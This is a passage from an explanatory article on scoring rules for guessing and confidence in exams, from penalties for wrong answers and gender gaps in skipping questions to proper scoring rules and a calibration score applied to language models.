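Despite this arithmetic, exam instructions for years told students not to guess if they were unsure. In 1967 the measurement specialist Frederick Davis objected that students who ignored this advice would probably outscore equally able students who followed it. By the time Frary wrote, almost all instructions encouraged students to guess whenever they could rule out an option, and discouraged only completely blind guesses.

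The calculation assumes that the options a student rules out are wrong. A student with a mistaken belief may cross out the right answer and guess among the rest. She then loses a quarter of a mark every time, while a more timid student with the same belief leaves the question blank and loses nothing.

Formula scoring doesn't give students a reason to abstain. If a student spreads her belief over five options, at least one must have a probability of 20% or more, so her best answer can never fall below the 20% threshold for answering. Budescu and Bar-Hillel (1993) argue more generally in *To Guess or Not to Guess* that, for a rational student who wants the highest expected score, answering is always at least as good as leaving a blank. The deduction removes the reward for blind guessing, but leaving a blank still scores no better on average than guessing. An examiner who wants unsure students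 to prefer a blank has to set the threshold above 1/k, where k is the number of options.

### The SAT, the JEE and the American Mathematics Competitions

The SAT, an American university admissions test, used the standard formula for decades. Each question had five options, and students lost a quarter of a mark for a wrong answer. The College Board, which runs the test, dropped the deduction in 2016, saying that it wanted students to give their best answer to every question. It had done the same in 2011 for its Advanced Placement exams, which test university-level courses taught in American high schools. Because neither exam now deducts marks for wrong answers, the confidence threshold for answering is zero on both.

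India's Joint Entrance Examination (Main), or JEE Main, taken by applicants to engineering degrees, still deducts marks for wrong answers. Applicants get 4 marks for a right answer, lose 1 for a wrong one and get nothing for a blank, according to the 2026 marking scheme published by NDTV, an Indian broadcaster. Answering therefore gains marks on average if the chance of being right is above 20%, the same threshold as on the old SAT. But the exam's multiple-choice questions have only four options, so a blind guess gains a quarter of a mark on average. The examiners would have to deduct one and a third marks for a wrong answer to reduce that average gain to zero.

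The deduction has a different effect on questions without options. According to NDTV's guide to the exam, each subject has 20 multiple-choice questions and 5 that require a number as the answer, and wrong answers lose marks on both kinds. The threshold is still 20%, but a student with no idea has almost no chance of guessing the right number. A blind guess therefore loses nearly a full mark on average, so here the student has a reason to abstain.

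The American Mathematics Competitions (AMC), a series of contests for school students, give credit for blanks instead of deducting marks. On the AMC 12, the paper for the oldest students, a right answer earns 6 points, a blank 1.5 and a wrong answer 0, according to the maths education company Art of Problem Solving. Answering therefore scores better on average than leaving a blank when the chance of being right is above 1.5/6 = 25%. The questions have five options, so a blind guess earns 1.2 points on average, 0.3 less than a blank. A student who can rule out one option breaks even by guessing, and one who can rule out two gains half a point on average.

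For several years in the early 2000s, a blank was worth 2.5 points, so students gained on average by answering only if their chance of being right was above 42%. A student who had narrowed the answer to three options did better to leave the question blank. In a manual from that period, the Mathematical Association of America (MAA), which organises the contests, told teachers to warn students that a blank was better than a guess "unless you are fairly sure of the answer". That advice was somewhat too cautious, because a student who was unsure which of two options was right would have averaged 3 points by guessing.

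| Exam | Right / blank / wrong | Options | Threshold | Average gain from a blind guess over a blank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAT until 2016 | 1 / 0 / −1/4 | 5 | 20% | 0 |
| JEE Main 2026, multiple choice | 4 / 0 / −1 | 4 | 20% | 0.25 |
| AMC 12, early 2000s | 6 / 2.5 / 0 | 5 | 42% | −1.3 |
| AMC 12 now | 6 / 1.5 / 0 | 5 | 25% | −0.3 |

A student who leaves all 25 questions of the AMC 12 blank scores 37.5 points out of 150 today and would have scored 62.5 under the earlier rule. Guessing blindly on every question gives an average score of 30 under either rule.

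### Do deductions make scores more accurate?

The main argument for deductions is that guessing adds luck to the scores. Suppose two students each know 30 answers out of 50 and have no idea about the other 20, which have five options each. With no deduction, both should guess all 20. Each can expect to guess 4 correctly, but could easily get anywhere from 1 to 7, so their scores could differ by 6 marks even though they know the same amount. If a deduction leads both students to leave the 20 questions blank, both score 30.

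If they guess anyway, the deduction makes the gap wider. A student with 1 lucky guess and 19 errors scores 26.25, and one with 7 lucky guesses and 13 errors scores 33.75, a gap of 7.5 marks. When nobody leaves a blank, formula scoring multiplies every difference between students' scores by the same factor (5/4 for five options) and ranks students exactly as a count of right answers would, so the deduction can reduce noise only by changing what students do.

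Studies of real and simulated tests have found little benefit from formula scoring. Frary reports that the research disagreed about whether it helps or harms, and that its effects were generally minimal. His 1982 simulation compared six ways of answering and marking multiple-choice tests, and found that formula scoring brought no discernible gain in accuracy. One likely reason is that few students taking an ordinary classroom test know nothing about many of the questions, so there is little blind guessing to prevent. Frary thought deductions might be worthwhile on very hard tests with a low pass mark, and on speed tests, where students would otherwise use the last few seconds to answer at random the questions they had not reached.

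Espinosa and Gardeazabal (2010) reached a more favourable conclusion about penalties in *Optimal Correction for Guessing in Multiple-Choice Tests*. They simulated students who choose whether to answer, using a standard statistical model that relates a student's ability and a question's difficulty to the chance of a right answer. In the simulations, a relatively high penalty gave the most accurate scores. This penalty put students who dislike risk at a disadvantage, but the bias was small compared with the measurement error that the penalty prevented. The result held whether or not students had partial knowledge, and when the exam had a pass mark.

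Budescu and Bar-Hillel instead recommended counting only right answers, because they were less confident that students behave as a scoring rule assumes. Students want different things from an exam and judge their own uncertainty imperfectly, and individual questions have quirks. A simple count is robust to all of this, because every student does best by answering every question. When wrong answers lose marks, they argue, it is very hard to give good advice to students who are not fully rational or who have some aim other than the highest expected score.

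Much of the disagreement is about how many marks cautious students give up. Two students with identical knowledge might each narrow 20 five-option questions down to two options per question. One guesses on all of them, gets 10 right and 10 wrong, and gains 10 − 2.5 = 7.5 marks. The other dislikes losing marks, leaves them blank and gains nothing. With no deduction, both would have guessed and gained 10. The examiner wanted to measure knowledge, but the 7.5-mark difference between them on these questions comes from their attitudes to risk.

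To test whether students leave blanks on questions they could partly answer, researchers can make them go back and answer what they skipped. In 1977, Rowley and Traub found that students did better than chance even on questions they believed they knew nothing about. Cross and Frary found the same for skipped questions that year, and also found that the marks students gave up were related to their personalities. Angoff and Schrader (1984) used large samples and saw no reason to think students would beat chance on the questions they had skipped. Two years later, Albanese reanalysed that study and estimated that success rates were above chance in one phase. Frary, who summarises all four studies, concluded that the number of students who lose marks this way is uncertain but that some certainly do.

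Some of those students misunderstand the rule. Surveys have found that many people believe random guessing will lower their score, when on average it makes no difference. Others may understand the rule but dislike losing a mark more than they like gaining one. *Prospect Theory Analysis of Guessing in Multiple Choice Tests* applies a psychological theory of this kind to exams. If losing a mark feels twice as bad as gaining one feels good, a deduction of 1/4 feels like 1/2, and a student will want to be 33% sure before answering instead of 20%.

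Giving credit for blanks, as the AMC does, might help because nobody sees marks taken away. However, Espinosa and Gardeazabal show in *On the strategic equivalence of multiple-choice test scoring rules* that, for students who dislike risk, this is not equivalent to deducting marks for wrong answers unless the examiner adjusts one of the rules. With five options, a right answer and a wrong one differ by 1.25 marks under the deduction, but by only 1 mark when a blank earns the equivalent credit of 0.2. A student who dislikes uncertainty about the total may therefore answer more readily when blanks earn credit.

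### Baldiga's experiment on who skips questions

If caution lowers marks, a group that is more cautious on average will score lower than an equally knowledgeable group that is less cautious. Most research on this question has compared men and women, because many studies have found that women take fewer risks. In ordinary exam results, a blank could reflect caution, low confidence or ignorance. Baldiga (2012), in *Gender Differences in Willingness to Guess*, designed a laboratory experiment that measured each separately.

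The 406 participants, all born after 1980, answered 20 questions from practice papers for the SAT's history tests. A right answer earned 1 point and a blank earned 0. About a quarter of the participants lost nothing for a wrong answer, and the rest lost a quarter of a point. The scoring with the penalty was a rescaled version of the JEE's rule for multiple-choice questions. Baldiga had removed one wrong option from each question, leaving four, so a blind guess gained 1/16 of a point on average even with the penalty. Anyone who wanted the highest expected score should therefore have answered every question.

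In the second part, participants accepted or declined 20 gambles with stated odds and the same payoffs as the test. For example, they might have a 60% chance of winning a point and a 40% chance of losing a quarter of a point. In the third part, they answered the same history questions again, with no option to skip, and reported how likely each answer was to be right. The payment for this part rewarded honest reports.

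With no penalty, only one person skipped anything. With the penalty, women skipped 2.84 questions on average and men 1.57.

| Version of the test with a penalty | Questions skipped by men | Questions skipped by women |
|---|---|---|
| Presented as history questions | 2.00 | 3.68 |
| Presented as an SAT | 1.06 | 2.04 |

In the second version, Baldiga told participants that the questions came from SAT practice papers and described how colleges use the scores. She had wondered whether this pressure would widen the gap between men and women. The SAT framing reduced skipping in both groups, perhaps because it reminded people of the advice to guess on the SAT after ruling out an option.

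Differences in knowledge did not explain the gap. Men got slightly more questions right in the third part (12.7 out of 20, against 11.9 for women), but women still skipped more than men with the same score. The gap was largest among those who knew least. In the less knowledgeable half of the group who took the penalised test as an SAT, men skipped 1.1 questions on average and women skipped 3.1.

Confidence also did not explain why women skipped more questions than men. Under the penalty, women and men reported similar confidence, averaging about 76%. Both groups were overconfident, since they got 60% to 64% of the questions right when they had to answer them all. Women skipped more questions than men who reported the same chance of being right.

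Attitude to risk explained part of the gap. The riskiest gamble that men accepted had, on average, a 39% chance of winning, compared with 43% for women. After controlling for knowledge, women were 6 percentage points more likely than men to skip a given question. Controlling for confidence and choices over gambles as well reduced the difference to 4 points. In the published version of the study, risk preferences account for less than half of the gap. Baldiga suggests, but could not test, that men may feel worse about skipping a question they could have got right, while women may feel worse about giving a wrong answer.

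The participants also treated the test differently from the gambles. About 65% of men and 80% of women declined a gamble with a 30% chance of winning, but both groups skipped fewer than half of the history questions they were about 30% sure of. People's attitudes to lotteries are therefore an imperfect guide to how they will behave in an exam.

Among people with the same knowledge, women scored nearly half a point lower than men on the 20-question test. That is about a tenth of a standard deviation, but it lowered a woman's rank by almost five places (each penalised version had about 150 participants). Each skipped question lowered the score by nearly a quarter of a point on average. A blind guess would gain only a sixteenth of a point on average, so people were evidently skipping questions they knew something about. An average loss of a quarter of a point corresponds to a 40% chance of being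 right, twice the 20% above which answering raises the expected score.

Baldiga's design gives strong evidence that the penalty caused the skipping, but the stakes were tiny. Each point was worth 50 cents, so a wrong answer cost about 12 cents, and only if the computer picked that part of the experiment for payment. There was also no time limit. Students whose university place depends on the result might take more care to learn the best strategy, or become even more cautious.

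### Evidence from real exams

Chile removed the deduction from its national university entrance exam, which made it possible to study the effect of penalties in a high-stakes test. When the country's Council of Rectors announced the change, it published sample papers of 80 questions each, so students had far more opportunities to skip than in the laboratory. *The impact of penalties for wrong answers on the gender gap in test scores* (Coffman and Klinowski, 2020) compared results before and after the change. (Katherine Coffman is the same economist as Katherine Baldiga.) Women had skipped many more questions than men under the deduction, and the reform shrank this gap. It also narrowed the gender gap in scores in mathematics, social science and chemistry, mainly among high-performing students.

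Chile's reform affected everyone at once, so the comparison is between candidates from different years, who may have differed in other ways. But the change in skipping is what we would expect from Baldiga's experiment, and the change in scores matters most for top scorers, who compete for places on selective courses.

Iriberri and Rey-Biel's *Brave Boys and Play-It-Safe Girls* examines the AMC's approach of giving credit for blanks, using about 10,000 test papers from a mathematics contest. Wrong answers always scored 0, while blanks scored 0 on half of the questions and 1 point on the other half. Girls left more blanks than boys even when a blank earned nothing, by 0.17 standard deviations, and the credit widened the difference by a further 0.14. Giving credit for blanks instead of deducting marks evidently doesn't remove the girls' disadvantage, as the credit increased their score gap by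 0.05 standard deviations and moved them about ten places further down the ranking.

The results also conflict with the laboratory finding that the gap disappears when blanks have no advantage. Children in a contest may not realise that guessing cannot lower their score when blanks and errors both score 0. Baldiga cites a study of high-school students in Jerusalem in which girls skipped more questions than boys, even though errors carried no penalty and all students had been told to guess when unsure.

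Two studies of Turkey's university entrance exam, which deducts marks for wrong answers, give a less worrying picture. In *Hit or Miss*, Akyol, Key and Krishna used students' answers to estimate how much they disliked risk. Women and high-ability students were significantly more risk-averse, but this had little effect on their scores. Akyol and colleagues concluded that the gain in accuracy justified the deduction. According to a column on the economics site VoxEU, deductions should help a university admit abler students, but they discriminate against cautious ones.

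Saygin and Atwater, in *Gender differences in leaving questions blank on high-stakes standardized tests*, found that the Turkish pattern depends on the subject. Women skipped significantly more questions than men among students taking the exam's quantitative track, but not in the other tracks. Within the quantitative track, the gap was larger in mathematics and on harder questions, while men skipped more in literature. Because the same students took the same exam, a general dislike of risk can't be the whole explanation. Their knowledge of each subject, or their confidence in it, probably mattered too.

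For *Gender Differences in Academic Performance*, Funk and Perrone ran a randomised experiment on a real microeconomics final exam at a Spanish university. More than 500 students sat the exam. Each version penalised wrong answers on some questions but not others, and the penalised questions varied at random between versions, so Funk and Perrone could compare students on the same questions with and without a penalty. Women did better than men on both types of question, and their lead was larger on those with penalties. Risk-averse students answered differently but did not get lower total scores.

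These results can be reconciled. When the threshold is close to a blind guesser's chance, answering many of the questions that a cautious student skips would gain her only a few hundredths of a mark each, on average, so a large gap in skipping can produce a small gap in scores. Cautious students also avoid losing marks on answers they were wrongly sure of. Skipping lowers scores more when students leave out questions on which they have substantial partial knowledge, as Baldiga's participants did. The effect therefore depends on the exam and on who sits it, so a result from one country may not hold in another.

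The most recent study, *Gender Differences in Willingness to Guess Revisited* (Diez-Rituerto, Gardeazabal and colleagues, 2026), compared candidates before and after a change to the multiple-choice exam that medical graduates in Spain take to compete for training posts. Until 2014 the exam had five options per question and deducted more than the standard formula, so a blind guess lost marks on average. In 2015 the examiners cut the options to four, which made a blind guess break even.

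Candidates answered nine more questions on average in 2015, according to WIA Report, a news site about women in academia, which covered an earlier version of the study in 2024. Differences between the two years' exams may explain some of the increase. In the earlier version of the study, men and women skipped about the same number of questions overall, but women skipped more than men in the top half of candidates and fewer in the bottom fifth. In the published paper, women answered fewer questions than men, and the change closed the gap only among candidates who answered most of the questions.

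Those candidates matter most in an exam that selects the top scorers, and the researchers suggested reducing or abolishing the penalty. That suggestion fits poorly with the 2010 simulation study, which Gardeazabal also co-wrote and which favoured a relatively high penalty. Only a penalty above the break-even level gives a student who knows nothing about a question a reason to leave it blank, but in the Spanish exam it also seems to have led well-prepared women to skip questions they could have answered.

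## From one penalty to proper scoring rules

With a single penalty, a student's decision to answer or leave a blank shows only whether her confidence is above or below one threshold. Students who are 60% and 95% sure may give the same answer, and a student who leaves a blank gets no marks for partial knowledge. In certainty-based marking, students answer every question and say how sure they are. The more confidence they express, the more marks they gain for a right answer and lose for a wrong one.

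Gardner-Medwin's *Confidence-Based Marking* describes the version that University College London (UCL) introduced for medical students in 1994. After each answer, the student chooses a confidence level of 1, 2 or 3.

| Level | Right | Wrong | Average marks with probability p of being right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | p |
| 2 | 2 | −2 | 4p − 2 |
| 3 | 3 | −6 | 9p − 6 |

A blank scores 0 and a wrong answer at level 1 loses no marks, so even a student with no idea does better to answer at level 1 than to leave a blank. Level 2 is better than level 1 when 4p − 2 > p, or p > 2/3 (about 67%). Level 3 is better than level 2 when 9p − 6 > 4p − 2, or p > 4/5 (80%). A student who is 75% sure averages 0.75 marks at level 1, 1 mark at level 2 and 0.75 at level 3, so she should choose level 2.

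The formula t = L/(1 + L) gives the same thresholds. Moving from level 1 to level 2 gains one more mark if the answer is right and loses two more if it is wrong, so the penalty is 2 and the threshold is 67%. Moving from level 2 to level 3 gains one more mark or loses four more, so the penalty is 4 and the threshold is 80%. Certainty-based marking is therefore the sum of three answer-or-abstain rules, with penalties of 0, 2 and 4. A student who chooses level 2 is in effect answering under the penalties of 0 and 2 and abstaining under the penalty of 4.

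Breaking a scheme into steps can also show that it is badly designed. Gardner-Medwin discusses a scheme used elsewhere that gives 1, 2 or 3 marks for a right answer and takes off 1, 2 or 3 for a wrong one. Each step up adds one mark if the answer is right and takes off one more if it is wrong, so all the thresholds are 50%. A student who is more than 50% sure should always choose level 3, and one who is less sure should leave the question blank. Students who honestly chose level 1 or 2 when they felt unsure would score lower than bolder classmates with the same knowledge.

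A scheme could have more levels, but students have to be able to use them. One five-level scheme awards 54 marks for a right answer at its second level and deducts 32 for a wrong answer at its third. Gardner-Medwin accepts that it rewards honesty in theory, but thinks it is too hard to remember.

### Results in medical exams

UCL's medical students practised with the scheme online before using it in exams, and saw how often they were right at each level of certainty. *Analysis of exams using certainty-based marking* (Gardner-Medwin, 2006) compared the certainty-based marks with a simple count of right answers in 17 exams, each with 250 to 300 true-or-false questions and more than 300 candidates. The certainty-based marks scored 92.4% on a standard measure of how consistently an exam's questions rank the same students, and the simple count scored 88.7%.

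Greater consistency doesn't prove that the marks measure knowledge better. If some students are habitually bolder than others, marks that depend on boldness will be consistent too. Gardner-Medwin therefore split each exam into odd-numbered and even-numbered questions, and used the marks on one half to predict the number of right answers on the other. Certainty-based marks predicted it better than the count of right answers did, with a correlation of 0.829 against 0.814. In the bottom third of each class, where examiners decide who passes, the correlations were 0.460 and 0.428. The gains are small, but they suggest that the confidence levels contain some information about what students know.

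These comparisons include a correction in the students' favour. When a student's accuracy at a confidence level fell outside the range for which that level was best, Gardner-Medwin rescored those answers at the level that matched the accuracy. This raised scores by 1.2% on average. Correcting for underconfidence added more than 2% on 18% of the papers, and correcting for overconfidence did so on 3.1%. The results therefore show how well the scheme works when scores are adjusted for students' misjudged confidence.

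Students were also more cautious in exams than in voluntary practice. Among 190 women and 141 men, however, Gardner-Medwin found no significant difference between the sexes in how often they were right at each level. Baldiga, by contrast, found a gender gap in skipping questions in the laboratory. The UCL students had much more practice, which may have corrected initial differences. Caution also loses fewer marks under this scheme. A student who is 75% sure does best to choose level 2, and on average loses a quarter of a mark by choosing level 1 but a full mark by leaving a blank.

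Gardner-Medwin hoped that the scheme would also make students think harder as they studied. The evidence that it improves learning is weaker than the evidence that students like it. *Certainty-based marking in a formative assessment improves student course appreciation* (Hendriks, Bakker and colleagues, 2019) found that using it in practice tests at Radboud University in the Netherlands made students like the course more but did not raise their final exam scores. *The Reliability and Medical Students' Appreciation of Certainty-Based Marking* (Smrkolj, Bančov and Smrkolj, 2022) surveyed medical students in Ljubljana, of whom 78% thought the scheme fair and 94% useful. Most wanted it in revision exams straight away but would have needed more practice before using it in graded ones.

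### Proper and strictly proper rules

The theory behind these schemes dates from the 1960s. The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti wrote in 1965 that "Partial knowledge exists. To detect it is necessary and feasible". Leclercq and Poumay (2004), in *Objective Assessment of Subjectivity*, quote this as the rationale for their work with students in Belgium. In one of their examples, 3,905 students entering university took a vocabulary test and stated their certainty in each answer. Right answers given with complete certainty made up 13% of the total, and wrong answers given with complete certainty made up 4%. Most answers fell between these extremes, and a count of right answers ignores the differences in certainty.

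Detecting partial knowledge requires honest reports, but students adapt to how they are marked. For some years, Leclercq and Poumay used marking systems with 12 different values. They found that these encouraged strategies such as reporting 60% certainty on every question, because that earned the most marks for the least risk.

Shuford, Albert and Massengill (1966), in *Admissible Probability Measurement Procedures*, worked out how to avoid this problem. They looked for scoring systems under which a student maximises her expected score if and only if she reports the probabilities she believes. For questions with two possible answers, they found the exact condition that these systems must meet and a method for generating a virtually unlimited number of them.

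Modern terminology splits that requirement in two. Suppose a person believes an answer has probability p of being right and reports probability q. A scoring rule is proper if reporting q = p gives an expected score at least as high as any other report, and strictly proper if every other report gives a lower expected score.

The CalScore formula used in quiz bowl is not proper, because anyone who is more than 50% sure can improve their expected score by claiming to be certain.

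A rule with one penalty is proper but not strictly proper. Suppose a student reports her confidence q, and a machine answers for her if q is above the threshold t and abstains otherwise. Answering is best if her true confidence p is above t, and abstaining is best if p is below t. An honest report makes the machine do whichever is best, so she can never expect a higher score by misreporting. But with a threshold of 75%, a student who is 90% sure gets the same score whether she reports 76%, 90% or 100%, so the examiner can tell only which side of 75% her confidence lies on.

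Certainty-based marking has the same limitation with three bands instead of two, since it can't distinguish a student who is 81% sure from one who is 99% sure. Each added threshold splits a band in two. With a threshold at every possible level of confidence, any two different reports would lead to different decisions at some threshold, and the rule would be strictly proper.

### Averaging over every threshold

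Dividing all the penalty rule's scores by 1 + L simplifies the calculation. It leaves the threshold t unchanged and makes a right answer worth 1 − t, a wrong answer −t and abstention 0. If y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, answering earns y − t.

Suppose a student is 70% sure of an answer and faces the same question under ten different thresholds. She answers under the seven that are below 70% and abstains under the other three.

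| Threshold | Decision | Score if right | Score if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | answer | 0.95 | −0.05 |
| 15% | answer | 0.85 | −0.15 |
| 25% | answer | 0.75 | −0.25 |
| 35% | answer | 0.65 | −0.35 |
| 45% | answer | 0.55 | −0.45 |
| 55% | answer | 0.45 | −0.55 |
| 65% | answer | 0.35 | −0.65 |
| 75% | abstain | 0 | 0 |
| 85% | abstain | 0 | 0 |
| 95% | abstain | 0 | 0 |
| Average | | 0.455 | −0.245 |

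An average over every threshold from 0 to 1 replaces the sum with an integral. A test-taker with confidence q answers when t is below q, so the average score is

∫₀^q (y − t) dt = qy − q²/2.

Because y is either 0 or 1, y² equals y, and the result can also take the form

(y − (y − q)²)/2.

At q = 0.7, this gives (1 − 0.09)/2 = 0.455 for a right answer and (0 − 0.49)/2 = −0.245 for a wrong one, as in the table. The term (y − q)² is the Brier score. Averaging the penalty rule over all thresholds therefore gives minus half the Brier score, plus half a point if the answer is right.

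If the true probability of being right is p, the expected average is pq − q²/2. This is highest at q = p, where it equals p²/2, and any other report lowers it by (p − q)²/2. A student who is 70% sure but reports 90% also answers under thresholds between 70% and 90%, where answering loses points on average, so her expected score falls from 0.245 to 0.225. Reporting 50% also lowers her expected score by 0.02, because she then abstains under thresholds between 50% and 70%, where answering gains points on average.

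The bonus for being right doesn't affect which confidence report is best, but it matters when test-takers choose their own answers. A student who gets everything wrong and always reports 0% confidence has a perfect Brier score of 0, while one who is right on 70% of questions and always reports 70% has a worse score of 0.21. With the bonus, the first student averages 0, the same as someone who answers nothing, and the second does better, averaging 0.245. When forecasters all predict the same event, such as rain tomorrow, they all get the same bonus, so it doesn't affect their ranking.

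### Schervish's theorem

The Brier score gives every threshold equal weight. *A General Method for Comparing Probability Assessors* (Schervish, 1989) showed that other weights produce other proper rules, and that every proper rule for a yes-or-no event comes from some set of weights, apart from technical exceptions. If the weights are positive at practically every threshold, the rule is strictly proper. Putting all the weight on one threshold gives the ordinary penalty rule.

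Raising a reported confidence from 70% to 71% gains a little if the answer is right and loses a little if it is wrong. Under a proper rule, someone who is exactly 70% sure must have nothing to gain from a tiny change, so the loss must be 0.7/0.3, or about 2.33, times the gain. This ratio is also the penalty that sets a 70% threshold for answering. The same argument applies at every level of confidence, so a proper rule consists of many small answer-or-abstain rules, one for each threshold at which its scores change.

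Pruss (2026), in *A Simple Integral Representation of Single-Event Scoring Rules*, gives a version that requires no assumptions about continuity and uses the penalty rule as its building block. An examiner can choose any schedule of rewards for right answers that doesn't fall as confidence rises. Pruss shows that if people are to have no reason to misreport their confidence, this choice determines the penalties, apart from a constant and the penalty for complete certainty.

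Machine learning researchers use the same result. In *Information, Divergence and Risk for Binary Experiments*, Reid and Williamson (2009) take as their basic unit a yes-or-no decision with unequal penalties for the two kinds of error. They use these decisions to connect proper scoring rules with several measures of information and of the difference between probability distributions.

### Weights for the logarithmic score

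The logarithmic score is the other widely used strictly proper rule. As a loss, where lower is better, it is −ln q if the answer is right and −ln(1 − q) if it is wrong. Forecasting sites grade people with variants of both scores, and developers have used proper scores as rewards when training language models.

*Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues, 2023) explains that getting the logarithmic score from answer-or-abstain decisions requires weighting each threshold t in proportion to 1/(t(1 − t)). This weight is 4 at a threshold of 50% and about 101 at 1% and 99%. Because it grows without limit near 0% and 100%, a weighted total of the scores for a right answer would be infinite. The calculation instead adds up the weighted points a test-taker misses compared with someone who knows in advance whether the answer is right.

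If the test-taker's answer is right, someone with that foresight would give it under every threshold. A test-taker with confidence q abstains when t is above q and misses out on 1 − t points at each of those thresholds. Multiplying by the weight gives 1/t, and integrating from q to 1 gives −ln q. If the answer is wrong, someone with that foresight would always abstain, while the test-taker loses t points at every threshold below q. Multiplying by the weight gives 1/(1 − t), and integrating from 0 to q gives −ln(1 − q).

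The heavy weights near 0% and 100% heavily penalise extreme errors. A wrong answer given with 99% confidence has a Brier score of 0.98 and a logarithmic loss of 4.6. At 99.9% confidence, the Brier score is just under 1, but the logarithmic loss rises to 6.9, and at 100% the logarithmic loss is infinite. Dimitriadis and colleagues quote the economist Reinhard Selten, who rejected the logarithmic score because under it, describing an extremely unlikely event as impossible is an "unforgivable sin".

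This difference can change which forecaster scores better. Dimitriadis and colleagues compared next-day solar flare forecasts from 2016 and 2017. The Korean Space Weather Agency had a better Brier score than Trinity College Dublin, 0.184 against 0.193. On the logarithmic score, Dublin had 0.587 and the Korean agency had infinity, because the agency had at least once given zero probability to an outcome that then occurred.

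Since no set of weights is right for every purpose, Dimitriadis and colleagues recommend plotting the average loss at each threshold. If one forecaster does better than another at every threshold, she also does better under any proper rule, whatever its weights. If the curves cross, which forecaster is better depends on how bad the user considers a false alarm compared with a missed event.

### The Behavioral Alignment Score

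Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *BAS*, applied the same averaging to language models. Their Behavioral Alignment Score, or BAS, starts from a user who asks a model a question, gets an answer with a stated confidence s, and accepts the answer only if s is at or above the user's threshold t. A right answer earns 1, a wrong one loses t/(1 − t), and a rejected answer earns 0. The BAS is the average over all thresholds from 0 to 1:

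- s if the answer is right
- s + ln(1 − s) if the answer is wrong.

A right answer scores s on average because the user accepts it at a fraction s of the thresholds and gains 1 point each time. For a wrong answer, the average loss is the integral of t/(1 − t) from 0 to s, which is −s − ln(1 − s). At 70% confidence, a right answer scores 0.7 and a wrong one −0.5. At 99%, a wrong answer scores −3.6.

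If the stated confidence is s and the true chance of being right is p, the expected score is s + (1 − p) ln(1 − s). Its slope is 1 − (1 − p)/(1 − s), which is zero only at s = p, so the BAS is strictly proper. By Pruss's theorem, it is essentially the only proper rule whose score for a right answer equals the stated confidence.

Schervish's theorem shows that the BAS, Brier and logarithmic scores all average decisions about whether to answer, although Wu and colleagues present the BAS as different in kind because they derive it from such decisions. The three scores differ in how much weight they put on each threshold, measured here on the scale where answering earns y − t.

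| Threshold | Brier score | BAS | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 1.01 | 101 |
| 50% | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 99% | 1 | 100 | 101 |

The BAS therefore penalises overconfidence almost as severely as the logarithmic score does, but penalises underconfidence much less. In an example from Wu and colleagues, two models each get one question right and one wrong. One states 99.9% confidence in both answers and the other 0.1%. The models have equal Brier scores and equal logarithmic scores, but the overconfident model has a BAS of −2.45 and the underconfident one 0.0005. A user of the second model would almost never accept its answers, so would gain or lose almost nothing.

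Wu and colleagues tested twelve models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 3.3, none of them among the strongest by late 2026. The questions came from SimpleQA, from MedQA, a set of multiple-choice questions in the style of American medical licensing exams, and from AIME, a mathematics competition. These five models show the range of results:

| Model | SimpleQA: right | SimpleQA: BAS | MedQA: right | MedQA: BAS | AIME: right | AIME: BAS |
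|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 29.9% | −0.48 | 92.1% | 0.76 | 66.7% | 0.45 |
| GPT-oss-120b | 12.0% | −0.66 | 91.0% | 0.74 | 75.0% | 0.57 |
| Llama 3.3 | 19.4% | −2.97 | 84.0% | 0.57 | 8.3% | −3.81 |
| Mistral Small | 10.9% | −1.63 | 80.0% | 0.47 | 5.0% | −1.68 |
| Phi-4 | 8.5% | −3.63 | 80.8% | 0.39 | 15.0% | −6.52 |

All twelve models scored above zero on MedQA and below zero on SimpleQA. On average across the thresholds, a user who relied on the models' stated confidence for SimpleQA questions would have done worse than one who ignored every answer. More accurate models generally scored higher, but Llama 3.3 answered more SimpleQA questions correctly than GPT-oss-120b and still had a far lower BAS, because it was more overconfident.

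The size of the negative scores depends partly on where confidence is capped. A wrong answer given with 100% confidence would score minus infinity, so Wu and colleagues capped confidence at 99.99%, which makes the worst possible score about −8.2. A cap of 99.9% would have made it −5.9. A model that reports high confidence as "1" can therefore score much worse than one that reports it as "0.99", even though few users would treat the two differently.

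Wu and colleagues got better scores from five of the models by asking for confidence differently. They asked for the three most likely answers to each SimpleQA question, with probabilities adding up to 100%. The BAS of Llama 3.3 rose from −2.97 to −0.25, but all five models still scored below zero.

### Why calibration is not enough

Wu and colleagues also corrected the confidence of those five models directly. They took 1,000 SimpleQA questions, measured how often each model was right at each level of stated confidence, and used the results to adjust its confidence on another 1,000 questions. For example, if a model's answers were right 20% of the time when it stated 95% confidence, the correction would turn 95% into 20%.

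This nearly fixed the models' calibration. The average gap between confidence and accuracy fell from between 61 and 89 percentage points to between 1.5 and 6. But the BAS rose only to between 0 and 0.03, barely better than abstaining on everything.

Llama 3.3, for example, got 19.4% of the SimpleQA questions right. A model that gave every answer a confidence of 19.4% would be perfectly calibrated and have a BAS of about 0.02, and the corrected Llama scored 0.024. With full confidence in its right answers and none in its wrong ones, it would have scored about 0.19. The correction removed the overconfidence but could do little to separate right answers from wrong ones, because it never reverses the order in which the model ranked them by confidence.

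How much a calibrated test-taker gains by telling reliable answers from doubtful ones depends on the penalty. Suppose two perfectly calibrated students each get 60 of 100 questions right. Anna reports 60% confidence in every answer. Ben reports 90% confidence on 50 questions and gets 45 of them right. On the other 50, he reports 30% and gets 15 right.

| Penalty | Threshold | Anna's score | Ben's score |
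|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 20% | 50 | 50 |
| 1 | 50% | 20 | 40 |
| 3 | 75% | 0 | 30 |

At a threshold of 20%, both students answer everything, and Ben's extra information makes no difference. At 50%, Ben leaves out his weaker answers, while Anna still has to answer all of hers. At 75%, Anna abstains on everything, and Ben answers the fifty he is 90% sure of.

Dimitriadis and colleagues separate these effects by splitting the average loss into three parts:

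average loss = miscalibration − discrimination + uncertainty.

Miscalibration measures how far the stated probabilities are from the observed frequencies. Discrimination measures how well the forecasts separate cases where the event happens from cases where it doesn't. Uncertainty is the loss from always stating the overall frequency. For Anna and Ben, the uncertainty part of the Brier score is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, and miscalibration is zero. Anna's discrimination is also zero, so her Brier score is 0.24. Ben's discrimination is 0.09, so his Brier score is 0.24 − 0.09 = 0.15.

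### Paying crowd workers by multiplication

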